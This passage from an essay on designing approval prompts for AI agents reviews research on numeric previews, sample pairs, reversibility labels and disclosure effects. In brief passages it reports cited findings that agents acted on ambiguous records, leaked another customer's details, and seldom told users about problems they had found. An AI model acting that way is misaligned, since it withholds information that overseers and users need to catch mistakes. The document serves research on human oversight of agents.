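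Reading time seems to be less of a problem. In an earlier experiment by Price and colleagues with 88 students, the icon arrays made no overall difference to how quickly people decided, although the analysis excluded the 2.8% of decisions that took more than ten seconds. But the game in that experiment showed only one chance and one stake, while an approval prompt also contains a command and an explanation. Anyone who wants the exact figure would also have to count icons unless the prompt prints it. For the address book, the grid adds little to the one-line sentence "Delete 4,120 of 4,300 contacts, leaving 180".

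### Making the people behind a number felt

Charities have long assumed that donors respond more to a person than to a statistic. Psychologists use the term "identified-victim effect" for a greater willingness to help someone whose name or face is known than someone anonymous. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying the victim made people offer more to help one sick child, but not to help a group of eight. If this effect were strong and general, it might help to show the face of one contact the agent was about to delete in the preview.

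The effect has not held up well. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002, which is practically zero. They also failed to reproduce a famous experiment on donations to a named child.

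A later attempt to repeat Kogut and Ritov's experiment, with 1,835 Americans, didn't find the effect either. Participants imagined having $5 to give, and many offered all of it, which may have hidden some differences. They offered about as much for one child as for eight, although the same $500,000 treatment would save either the one or all eight. This scope insensitivity persisted even when the children were identified.

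Some designers try to humanise a chart by drawing a separate figure for each person. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) cites a 2021 review and large experiment by Morais and colleagues as evidence that such charts have at most a very small effect on people's willingness to help.

Lee-Robbins and Adar tested whether stories and data work better together. They showed 460 people a video of about five and a half minutes on hunger and displacement in Somalia. One version used photographs and stories of individuals, another used charts and statistics, and a third alternated between the two. Afterwards, viewers could donate any part of a real $2 bonus. The average donation was $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the data and $0.75 after the mixture.

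Only the difference between the stories and the mixed video was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that data alone raises less money than stories. The mixed video may have done worst because it switched between stories and data several times. A prompt with one number and one name is very different from that video, but designers shouldn't assume that adding an emotional example to a number makes the number more effective.

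### Stronger feeling and better judgement

These experiments are also limited as a guide to previews in a more basic way, because they don't measure how well people judged the situation. There is no correct amount to donate to Somalia, so a larger donation shows only that people were more moved.

Fansher and colleagues measured feelings, beliefs and behaviour separately. On the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, they showed people information about the risk of catching Covid at dinner. They analysed the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their household. Some saw a bar graph of the risk that someone at a table of ten was infected. Others saw the graph with part of a personal account of a serious case, the full account alone, or a series of icon arrays showing step by step where the risk figure came from.

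People who read only the personal account were about 8 points more worried, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who saw only the graph. Icon arrays raised worry by about 5 points, as did the graph and account together, but neither difference met the study's strict threshold for significance. The groups' estimates of the risk itself did not differ significantly. Among the 407 people who reported back some weeks later, about the same proportion of each group said they had changed their plans.

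Other designs are meant to improve the judgement itself. Verma, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Resource Allocation Tools to Promote Fair Allocation*, had people divide $3,000 between two aid programmes, one for 3 children and one for 12. The researchers counted a division as fair if every child received the same amount, $200. About 40% of people divided the money fairly when they saw only text giving the total for each programme, compared with about 80% when text and pictures showed the amount for each child.

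The difference was smaller in a second experiment with clearer instructions. In both experiments, adding a picture without changing which amounts were shown had no clear effect. The benefit seems to have come from giving people the figure they needed, so they didn't have to work it out.

Suppose the preview for the address book clean-up showed a photograph of the user's grandmother with the words "This contact will be deleted". That would probably alarm most people. But if the address book has duplicate entries for her, a correct clean-up also deletes some of them. The photograph would look the same whether the agent was removing a duplicate or her only entry, so it could make users more cautious but couldn't help them tell which was happening. They need to know whether an entry for her will remain.

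### Lists and personal examples

Showing people their own data can still make a request more concrete. Marian Harbach and colleagues tested this in 2014 with Android phones, which then asked people to accept an app's permissions when they installed it. The researchers added examples of the user's own data that the app would be able to access to the request. In two experiments, people who saw these examples made more privacy-conscious choices about which apps to install. The examples also caused negative feelings, which the researchers thought made people pay more attention.

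This is encouraging, because the participants were making a choice much like the one in an approval prompt. But more privacy-conscious choices aren't always better. The request could show the same holiday photo for an honest photo editor as for an app that stole pictures, so some of the effect may have been general caution.

A preview of an agent's action can list the affected items, which can reveal a mistake directly. AI agents also sometimes respond better to a list than to a count. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. The search tool either listed both reservations or returned one of them with a count of two. Across 18 agents that reliably acted when there was only one match, the agents went ahead in 65% of runs with the count and 24%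 with the list.

This gap did not appear in another set of tasks, in which the user wrongly said that something, such as a folder, was empty. The 27 agents acted in 28% of runs when the tool counted the one item inside and 29% when it listed the item. In the reservation tasks, unlike the older agents, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second reservation when the tool only counted it, and then never went ahead with the cancellation.

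Zhao and colleagues tested software, not people, so their results can't show how a human approver would respond, but they do suggest an idea to test. In the folder tasks, the count contradicted something the user had just said. A bare count may be enough for people too when it conflicts with a clear expectation, as in "You expected about 50. This will delete 4,120," while a list may matter more when they have no such expectation.

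Lists can also expose private information. In the same study's simulated shop, a search that returned every customer with the same name and postcode led agents to reveal the other customer's details in roughly a third of conversations. A preview that names patients could similarly expose them to an engineer who has no reason to know who they are. Masking details would reduce this risk but make mistakes harder to spot.

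### A sample of the contacts

Nobody will read a list of 4,120 deletions, so the preview has to show a sample. A sample of names alone would have the same weakness as the grandmother's photograph. It is better to show each entry the agent will delete beside the entry it will keep:

| Preview | What the user sees | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Count | "Delete 4,120 of 4,300 contacts, leaving 180" | Whether the entries are duplicates |
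| Icon array | 96 of 100 squares filled | Whether the entries are duplicates, and the exact number |
| Sample of pairs | "Delete Priya Shah, keep Tom Becker (same phone number)", and four more pairs | The total, and any rare mistakes |

If the address book really contained 24 copies of everyone, the count and the icon array would look the same, but the pairs would read "Delete Tom Becker, keep Tom Becker". A sample of pairs could therefore help the user refuse the bad clean-up and approve the good one. This is reasoning from the example, since none of these experiments tested such a preview on people.

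A small random sample is very good at revealing a common mistake. If w of the N deletions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of k pairs contains none of the wrong ones is approximately

P(miss) ≈ (1 − w/N)^k

If 3,500 of the 4,120 deletions are wrong because of the shared switchboard number, the chance that five random pairs all look fine is less than 1 in 10,000. But if only 40 deletions are wrong, five random pairs will include none of them about 95% of the time. The user would then have to check about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

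The most harmful loss may be a single entry, such as the only number the user has for a relative abroad. A random sample of ten has about a 1 in 400 chance of including it. The user would see ten obvious duplicates and approve the deletion with more confidence than if the preview had shown only the count.

The software can reduce this danger by choosing some pairs that look risky, such as those whose names differ most or those with entries the user calls most often. The agent that proposed the deletion shouldn't choose the examples, because a misunderstanding that led it to match the wrong entries could also lead it to pick examples that look convincing. Showing the first ten matches isn't safe either, since they may all come from the same part of the alphabet.

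Risky examples create the opposite problem if the user assumes they are typical. Someone who sees five doubtful matches may refuse a clean-up in which the other 4,115 are fine. The preview should therefore show how the examples were chosen, perhaps with three pairs under "Chosen at random" and three under "Least similar names". It should also include the count, because six pairs look the same whether the agent will delete 41 contacts or 4,120.

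## Telling people whether an action can be undone

A count and a few sample pairs help the user judge whether the clean-up of the address book is a mistake. Reversibility affects how much harm a mistake would do. The software keeps a backup for 30 days, so a designer might add "This can be undone" to the prompt. This message could mean that the user can restore the contacts with one click, or that a support team can probably recover them if the user writes in within a month. It also leaves out what would happen to any contacts the user adds before the backup is restored.

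### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of reversibility for agents' actions. The examples in this table are invented:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act | Searching the address book |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy of the earlier state | Act, then notify the user | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
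| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved | Booking a hotel room with a $40 cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of work | Ask every time | Removing a colleague's access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without the user's authorisation | Emailing a file to a customer |

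An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. The software must have a full record of the earlier state. The person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The same command can therefore fall into different classes. Deleting the contacts is R1 if the user can restore them from a backup without help, R3 if only the provider's support staff can restore them, and R4 if there is no backup.

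A message that someone has already read fails the third requirement. The agent can delete it from a public channel and make the channel look as it did before, but the readers still know its contents. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the software has a delete button. But they classify an edit to a shared document only by whether it can be reversed, even if it incidentally alerts the document's followers. This choice is debatable because an alert can also reveal something.

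A preview would still need to show the scale of an action alongside its class, because the classes don't measure how much harm an action does. Deleting an empty test folder with no backup is irreversible but trivial, and a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

### When undoing destroys later work

Restoring a backup can erase later work, even if it recovers the earlier state perfectly. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edits a file and then a colleague edits it too. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores the saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

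| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

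Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work but also leaves the agent's mistake in place for a person to sort out.

In other cases, undoing an agent's action removed someone else's work. Deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added. In Git, which stores successive versions of a project as "commits", a command to step back one commit removed a contributor's later commit from the current version of the project and kept the agent's.

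Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on details that a preview is unlikely to capture. For example, an agent might close a browser tab containing a half-written draft. In the browser versions tested, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and ran them on small invented files. The cases show that an undo command can fail or do damage, but not how often this happens.

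The address book has the same weakness. Suppose the user adds 15 new contacts before discovering the mistake 20 days later. If restoring the backup replaces the whole address book, those 15 will disappear. Merging the backup into the current address book would keep them, but only if the provider supports merging.

### How far to trust the labels

Someone has to decide how recoverable each tool's actions are. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft a registry of 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, only 75 matched the registry, while 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class and six put it in a more recoverable one.

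Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 tools labelled "no effect" and 30 of 34 labelled "irreversible", but on only one of the 31 labelled "restorable". This disagreement is worrying because "restorable" is the label that would let an agent change things without asking.

The 51% match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. Sufi, a co-author, made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong because the AI overlooked an option that let a search tool write a file. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who would see a change or carry out the recovery. The sample also included every tool labelled restorable or compensable, though these are rare in the registry. If the sample had matched the registry's mix of classes, the match rate would have been about 74%. It would take independent reviewers to establish which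 labels are right.

Software could instead rely on hints that developers attach to their tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive, among other things. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the registry. Thirteen of them differed because the hints can't express "compensable". More seriously, ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry were marked as read-only in their hints.

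If software asked for approval at R2 and above, switching from the registry to the hints would remove the prompt for 20 tools and add one for 41. The registry is itself a draft, so these aren't counts of errors. But a user who sees "can be undone" in a preview has good reason to want to know where the claim came from.

### What people say they want

Users seem to care about whether they can take an action back. In the study *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks and rated each from 1 to 5. In one task, the agent sent an email without showing a preview. The students' desire for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for that task and at most 2.85 for the others, while their trust averaged 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the others. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, including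 one who had told the agent to send the email.

The researchers had rated a different task, checking which file to submit for a grade, as having the highest stakes. Students' desire to approve the agent's action averaged 2.40 for that task, the lowest of the five. But the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it, so the student had little to approve.

The study can't show that irreversibility caused the reaction to the email. Sending it was irreversible, but it also reached an outsider and involved a social relationship, and no other task separated these factors. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the reaction. A cleaner experiment would include an irreversible action that nobody else sees, such as permanently deleting a private file, and a visible one that the user can take back, such as a calendar invitation.

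People also need to be told about actions they can undo. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file during another task, even though they could have deleted it in a second.

Professionals report similar caution. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23% said they would never allow deletion. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. An agent had once asked one interviewee for permission to delete the C drive. That interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion personally and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

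Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action can be rolled back and how. This seems sensible, but the survey figures cover deletion in general and don't separate deletions that are easy to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse. The figures are also self-reports from volunteers, and people who say they read deletion requests carefully may not do so when they are busy.

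### Asking first or offering undo

Designers disagree about whether software should ask before it acts or act first and make undoing easy. The case for undo long predates AI agents. *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, about an early document editor, says that fear of an unrecoverable error makes people "overly timid and cautious" and presents an undo key as a remedy. For agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log of everything the agent has done, with an undo button beside each reversible action, and regular snapshots of documents and code. If an action can't be undone, the software should make this clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email.

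Unlike a prompt, undo doesn't interrupt the user, and it lets them judge the actual result instead of a prediction. In the address book example, seeing "180 contacts" at the top of the list might alarm the user more than a warning would.

However, undo works only for mistakes the user notices, and agents often leave out information that would help the user notice them, such as the existence of a second matching record. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes acted on one record when a search had found several. Making the action reversible made four of the 13 agents 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act in one version of the task. In another version, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the cases where they acted.

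Asking first is clearly better for a disclosure, because no later step can reverse it. For other actions, the choice depends on how burdensome the prompts are, and people tend to pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Waghmare and Sufi's default policy combines both approaches by asking only about actions rated R2 or above. When they applied it to recorded agent sessions, it didn't reduce the number of prompts, because few of the changes qualified as restorable. The policy would have produced 1,904 prompts in 1,209 ordinary sessions, about 1.6 per session, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before anything that changes data. Saving a copy before eligible file edits removed only one prompt.

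An interface can also make people feel more able to recover without improving the outcome. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore and which effects it can't reverse. In an experiment, 37 people supervised an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window, with the agent's work replayed from the same recordings.

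| | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control over recovery, from 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Rollbacks | 17, by 11 people | 4, by 2 people |
| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

TaskVM also had editable fields, progress reports and independent checks, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reversibility labels. In a separate automated test, its rollback restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Users who feel more in control because of a rollback button could easily overestimate what it can do.

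### Whether undo makes people less careful

If people know they can undo an action, they may think less before taking it. Several experiments support this, though none involved approving an agent's actions. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, had people solve a puzzle and made only the undo operation harder to use. People then planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Forced delays after each move had a similar effect in another puzzle, and delays also increased planning in an office-style task.

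In *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, participants connected cities on a map with a limited budget for roads. When they could undo their choices, they planned less thoroughly at first but ended up with better routes. They mostly used undo to correct errors, and used it more precisely when the errors were larger.

These results are compatible. Undo made people less careful in both cases, but people on the map task could see their errors and fix them completely. A user who approves the deletion of a few wrong contacts may not notice the error for months. So undo is probably a good substitute for care only when the consequences appear quickly, as with a badly formatted document.

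People's own accounts also suggest that undo encourages risk. In *Just Undo It* (2024), a study of undo in shared virtual reality, participants said they were "not afraid to make mistakes" and were willing to "take risks". Undo made them feel more successful, but it didn't necessarily improve their actual success. However, five studies in *How decision reversibility affects motivation* generally found that reversible decisions made people focus more on avoiding bad outcomes than on achieving good ones. This doesn't fit the idea that undo simply makes people careless.

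A short delay before confirmation can also encourage care. Gould, Cox and colleagues, in *Now Check Your Input*, found that a brief forced pause made people more likely to check data they had entered, while longer pauses led them to switch to other tasks. A prompt for an irreversible action could disable the "yes" button for a moment, but during a long wait the user might start reading email.

Some loss of care is reasonable, because a recoverable mistake costs less. The expected cost of approving a bad action is

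L = q × r + (1 − q) × H

where H is the loss if nobody repairs the damage, r is the cost of repairing it, and q is the chance that the user notices in time and the repair works. If a needless refusal costs k, the user should refuse when the chance of a mistake is above k / (k + L).

Suppose that rebuilding the address book by hand would take 50 hours, restoring the backup would take one hour, and q is 90%. Then L is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 hours. If a needless refusal costs half an hour, the thresholds are:

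| What the user believes | Expected cost of a mistake | Refuse if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| There is no backup | 50 hours | 1% |
| The backup works 90% of the time | 5.9 hours | 8% |
| The backup always works | 1 hour | 33% |

The backup justifies approving somewhat riskier deletions. But a user who takes "This can be undone" as a guarantee would also approve deletions with a 20% chance of being wrong, which is too high.

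Telling users accurately whether an action can be undone makes previews harder to evaluate. Users should approve more recoverable actions, including some bad ones, so the unsafe approval rate could rise even though they are deciding better. An experiment would need to measure how much harm mistakes cause as well as how many there are, or report approvals of recoverable and unrecoverable actions separately.

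### How people feel about reversible choices

People's enthusiasm for undo is also a poor guide to how much it helps them. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), students printed two of their own photographs and gave one away. Some could swap the prints within a few days, while others had to make a final choice. Those who couldn't swap came to like the print they kept more, relative to the other one, than those who could. Only one student swapped. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, didn't expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

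The students with a final choice may have chosen more carefully, as O'Hara and Payne's results would suggest. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran another experiment, in which people chose an art poster and then learned whether they could swap it. Again, only those with a final choice came to like their poster more. Yet when the researchers described both versions to 89 other students, 66% preferred the one that allowed a swap.

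Both experiments were small, with 25 and 29 people in the main comparisons, and the poster result barely reached statistical significance. Later work supports their findings. In an experiment reported in *Keeping one's options open*, people felt more regret after a reversible decision and had less working memory available. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* calls the evidence for lower satisfaction and more regret unequivocal, though the original experiments alone could not support so strong a claim.

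However, an approval prompt shouldn't be judged by how satisfied people are with their decisions. Someone who can't recover their contacts has no reason to become happier about deleting them, and slight regret over a reversible deletion could be useful if it prompts the user to check it. The finding about working memory may matter more to someone who supervises agents all day, since a long list of actions they could still reverse might distract them. This is speculative, because these experiments involved one decision at a time.

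### A deadline, a cost and what would be lost

A yes-or-no label can be misleading in either direction, as these invented examples show:

| Action | Yes-or-no label | Fuller statement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 4,120 contacts | Can be undone | You can restore them yourself until 4 January. This will remove any contacts you add after today. |
| Disable a colleague's account | Can be undone | Only an administrator can restore it, usually within a day. |
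| Cancel a $260 flight | Can't be undone | You will get $210 back. A new ticket may cost more. |
| Email a client | Can't be undone | You can't recall the email. You can send a correction. |

The label "can be undone" leaves out that the user would lose new contacts and go a day without an account. If the flight is labeled "can't be undone", it looks as final as the email, even though the user would get most of the money back.

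The fuller statements give a deadline, a cost, who can reverse the action, or what would remain lost, depending on which matters most. Including all four would be too much for most prompts. For the contacts, the deadline and the effect on new entries seem most important. A date is better than "30 days" because the user doesn't have to remember when the period began. No experiment described here compared such statements with a simple label, so the support for them comes from the recovery tests and the calculation above.

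The statement also has to be true when the user reads it. Waghmare and Sufi's design treats an action as restorable from a backup only after confirming that the earlier state has been saved. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. A prompt could likewise mention the backup only after the software has checked that it exists and covers all the contacts the agent will delete.

The user would probably notice the original clean-up within a day, because it would leave just 180 contacts, but might not discover a smaller mistake before the 30-day backup expires. If the user needs a particular contact, such as a relative abroad, about once a year at random, the chance of needing it within those 30 days is only about 8%, so the backup would probably expire before the user noticed it was missing. If the agent wrongly deleted 40 such contacts, the user would have about a 96% chance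 of needing at least one of them in that time.

The software could reduce this risk by sending a reminder a few days before the deadline. The reminder would be more useful if it listed any deleted contacts who had called or written since the clean-up, because the user is most likely to want those back.

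## What numbers shown at the moment of choice have changed in practice

Clear wording, comparison figures and pictures can help people understand a number, but people who understand it may still make the same choice. Researchers have measured real choices in restaurants, payday loan stores, credit card accounts and phone settings, where people saw a number while choosing or shortly before. Standard labels changed behaviour very little. The largest effects came from showing people a total cost that most hadn't worked out themselves.

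### Standard figures on menus and bills

Calorie labels have the strongest evidence. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They combined the results of 16 randomised studies, with 9,850 participants, that compared food choices with and without the labels. The labels would lead people to choose about 11 fewer kilocalories in a typical 600-kilocalorie meal, a reduction of 1.8%. The reviewers rate this evidence as high certainty, so the effect is probably both real and that small.

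People may also eat less of what they choose, by about 35 kilocalories per meal. The reviewers have little confidence in that estimate because all eight studies behind it took place in laboratories and lasted less than a day.

The effect on choices was also larger in ordinary laboratories (about 54 kilocalories per meal) than in restaurants (about 9). The laboratory figure came from only two studies, and the variation between settings wasn't statistically significant. Still, a company that tests a preview on volunteers in a laboratory should probably expect a smaller effect among people at work.

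A US law passed in 2009 requires credit card statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making only the minimum payments. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2013) found that the share of account holders who paid the 36-month amount rose by 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 5.7%. The study used data on 160 million accounts, and its comparison group was small business cards, which the law didn't cover.

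The increase was about one account in 200. In a later version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that customers paid more overall. The increase may have been too small to affect the total, or some customers who would have paid more may have paid the printed amount instead. If the second explanation is right, previews that offer a ready-made alternative carry a similar risk. A user may choose "Delete only the 38 exact copies" because it is on the screen, even if a different clean-up would be better.

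### A cost that adds up

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, usually with a fee of $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. Many borrowers can't repay it then, so they renew it and pay the fee again. At $15 per $100, a $300 loan costs $45 for two weeks and $270 if renewed for three months, but the price list in the store shows only the fee for one pay period.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, asked 185 borrowers what a payday loan would cost over three months. About 40% said they didn't know, and most of the others gave the fee for a single period without multiplying it by the number of times they might pay it.

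In their main experiment, Bertrand and Morse worked with a national lender at 77 stores in 11 states. Clerks hand over the cash in an envelope, so the researchers printed information on the envelopes and randomly varied it by store and day. About a fifth of the borrowers they approached agreed to take part, 1,441 people in all. A control group received the lender's ordinary envelope. The others received one of these versions:

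| Information on the envelope | Details | Reduction in borrowing per pay period |
|---|---|---|
| Fees added up in dollars | $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, against $2.50 and $15 on a credit card | $55 (23%) |
| Annual interest rate | 443%, against 16% on a credit card and 18% on a car loan | $38 (16%) |
| Typical renewals | A picture of how many times people renew before repaying | $28 (12%) |

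Over roughly the next four months, borrowers in the control group took a loan in about 54% of pay periods. The rate was about 6 percentage points lower among borrowers who saw the dollar fees, a fall of 11%. Only this version consistently reduced how often people borrowed, but the differences between the three versions weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing dollars works better than showing interest rates.

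The clerk handed customers the envelope after they had signed for the loan, so the information could affect only later loans. The dollar version reduced borrowing by 3.5 points in the first pay period afterwards and 6.4 points in the second. Bertrand and Morse suggest that people needed time to adjust their budgets before they could stop borrowing.

A much larger test began in Texas in January 2012, when the state started requiring lenders to give customers a notice combining all three kinds of information before every payday loan. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, compared lending there with lending in states whose payday laws hadn't changed. Loan volume in Texas fell by 13% relative to those states (12% in the journal version, Wang and Burke 2022). The effect didn't fade during the six months they studied, although borrowers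 saw the notice every time. Prices stayed about the same, and the number of open stores didn't change.

The notice combined several figures, so the overall fall in borrowing can't show which one mattered, but one pattern suggests it was the added-up cost. Borrowers who were paid monthly cut their borrowing by 17%, compared with 9% to 11% for those paid more often. Monthly borrowers are more likely to stay in debt for a whole year, so the cost of repeated renewals is more relevant to them. They also face lower annual interest rates, because their loans are longer and the fee doesn't depend on the loan's length. If people had reacted mainly to the interest rate, monthly borrowers should have reacted least.

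### Counts and audiences in apps

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, studied a number more like an agent's record count. They gave 23 Android users a settings screen for blocking apps' access to personal data. After a week, the users also began to receive up to one message a day, for eight days, stating how many times apps had accessed their location, contacts, calendar or call log and naming three of the apps.

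In a survey afterwards, all the participants understood the message, but far fewer messages led anyone to block an app:

| Response to 125 messages | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the settings | 53 | 42% |
| Chose to keep sharing | 31 | 25% |
| Ignored the message | 41 | 33% |
| Restricted an app within ten minutes of opening the settings | 17 | 14% |

Letting an app keep its access can be reasonable, since a weather app, for example, has a good use for its user's location. But an approval log would also record informed consent from one participant who chose "keep sharing" because she was at work and had no time, and who said she would otherwise have changed the settings.

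Participants were more likely to open the settings when the count was higher. All eight interviewees said the number was what caught their attention, and one responded to a count of 4,182 with "are you kidding me?" This is the most direct field evidence here that the size of a count affects what people do. However, the first message about each type of data covered 14 to 18 days and the second only four, so the second count would usually have been lower, and by then the messages were also less of a surprise. Among 41 pairs of messages about the same type of data, users opened the settings after 23 of the first messages and 11 of the second. The drop could reflect the lower counts, the repetition, or the fact that some users had already made the changes they wanted.

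The study also had no separate control group. In the week before any messages arrived, participants made 272 restrictions with only the settings screen. They made 122 during the eight days with messages, 95 of them in response to a message. Interest in the screen had fallen sharply by then, so the messages probably revived it. But an easy way to act may have mattered at least as much as the number. This suggests putting a "Show the contacts" button beside "4,120" in an approval prompt.

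Other researchers have tried telling people who will see what they share. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues tested three interventions on Facebook: reminders of a post's audience, a delay before posting, and feedback on the post's content. They ran a three-week trial with 21 users, then a six-week trial with 28. The audience reminders could prevent unintended disclosures without much burden, but users found the delay helpful and annoying. In *Not all my friends are friends*, Ghosh (2021) studied similar reminders with 35 users over six weeks, for posts that reveal a user's location.

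These trials are too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect. They also concern who is in the audience more than how large it is. A user may be comfortable with 300 friends seeing a post until they remember that one of them is their manager. Similarly, when an agent is about to send an email, the recipient's name and employer are much more informative than "1 recipient".

### Which features go with larger effects

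The payday notices reduced borrowing by about 12% to 23%, while calorie labels reduced the calories people chose by about 2%. The two settings differ in too many other ways to credit the running total for the larger effect. Borrowers could save hundreds of dollars, compared with a few calories for diners. Wang and Burke also note that a payday loan is a simple product with few features, which may make a notice about it easier to use.

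Comparing formats within one setting is more informative. In the envelope experiment, dollar totals worked slightly better than interest rates, though chance could explain the gap. Clarke and colleagues compared plain calorie labels with labels that also expressed the calories as an amount of exercise. The plain labels reduced calories by about 13 kilocalories per meal and the exercise labels by about 9. Only two studies tested exercise labels, so they could still have a modest advantage. Familiar units helped people remember and compare government spending, but they haven't clearly changed what people order.

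The most plausible explanation for the larger effects may be that the figure contradicted what people believed. Someone who thinks three months of borrowing costs $45 learns that it costs $270. A phone user who thinks an app only occasionally checks their location learns that it did so thousands of times. Most diners already know that a burger has more calories than a salad, so a calorie label may add little. No study here tested this explanation by measuring people's expectations before showing them the figure. If it is right, a count should work best when the prompt also shows the amount the user requested.

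It is also unclear how much of the change came from better understanding. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a research centre's summary of the envelope experiment, concludes that financial literacy may have a substantial effect on borrowing. But the researchers' survey reached too few borrowers to show whether those who saw the dollar fees understood or remembered them better. Some may have borrowed less because they took the envelope as a warning.

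### Fewer loans or better choices

These studies mostly measured whether people chose less of something, not whether they chose well. Some people have good reasons to take a payday loan, so a notice that deterred everyone equally would make people more cautious without helping them judge whether a loan was right for them.

More than 80% of payday loans are followed by another within 14 days. If the Texas notice had mainly discouraged people who were heading for repeated renewals, the renewal rate among the remaining loans should have fallen. Wang and Burke found that the rates of renewal, late payment and default all changed by less than one percentage point. On this rough check, the notice seems more likely to have made borrowers cautious in general. However, monthly borrowers, who are more prone to long debts, responded more strongly, which suggests that the notice had some selective effect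 too.

The phone study provides limited evidence on whether refusals were needless. During the eight days with messages, three participants restored a total of six permissions because an app had stopped working properly. That is few compared with the 122 restrictions, but people notice only the failures that affect something they use.

Rules changed behaviour much more than notices did. Austin and Dallas limited payday loans to 20% of a borrower's gross monthly income and required borrowers to repay at least a quarter of the original loan with each renewal. Once the cities began enforcing these rules, loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas. An organisation could likewise stop its agents from deleting more than 1,000 records at a time. The limit would work even if nobody read the prompt, but it would also block large deletions that were correct.

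### From diners and borrowers to approvers

A diner who reads "1,200 kcal" and still orders the burger may have understood the label and decided the burger was worth it. The user with the duplicate contacts does not want to delete 4,120 entries. If the figure shows that the agent has misread the request, the user no longer has a reason to approve. An accurate preview could therefore affect decisions about bad proposals much more than a calorie label affects what people order.

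On the other hand, a diner has to choose something from the menu, so they have some reason to read it. An approver can accept an agent's finished proposal with one click. Because the agent is usually right, they usually expect to say yes and may not look at the figure at all. Many approval prompts also offer only yes or no, whereas a diner can order a smaller dish and a borrower can take a smaller loan.

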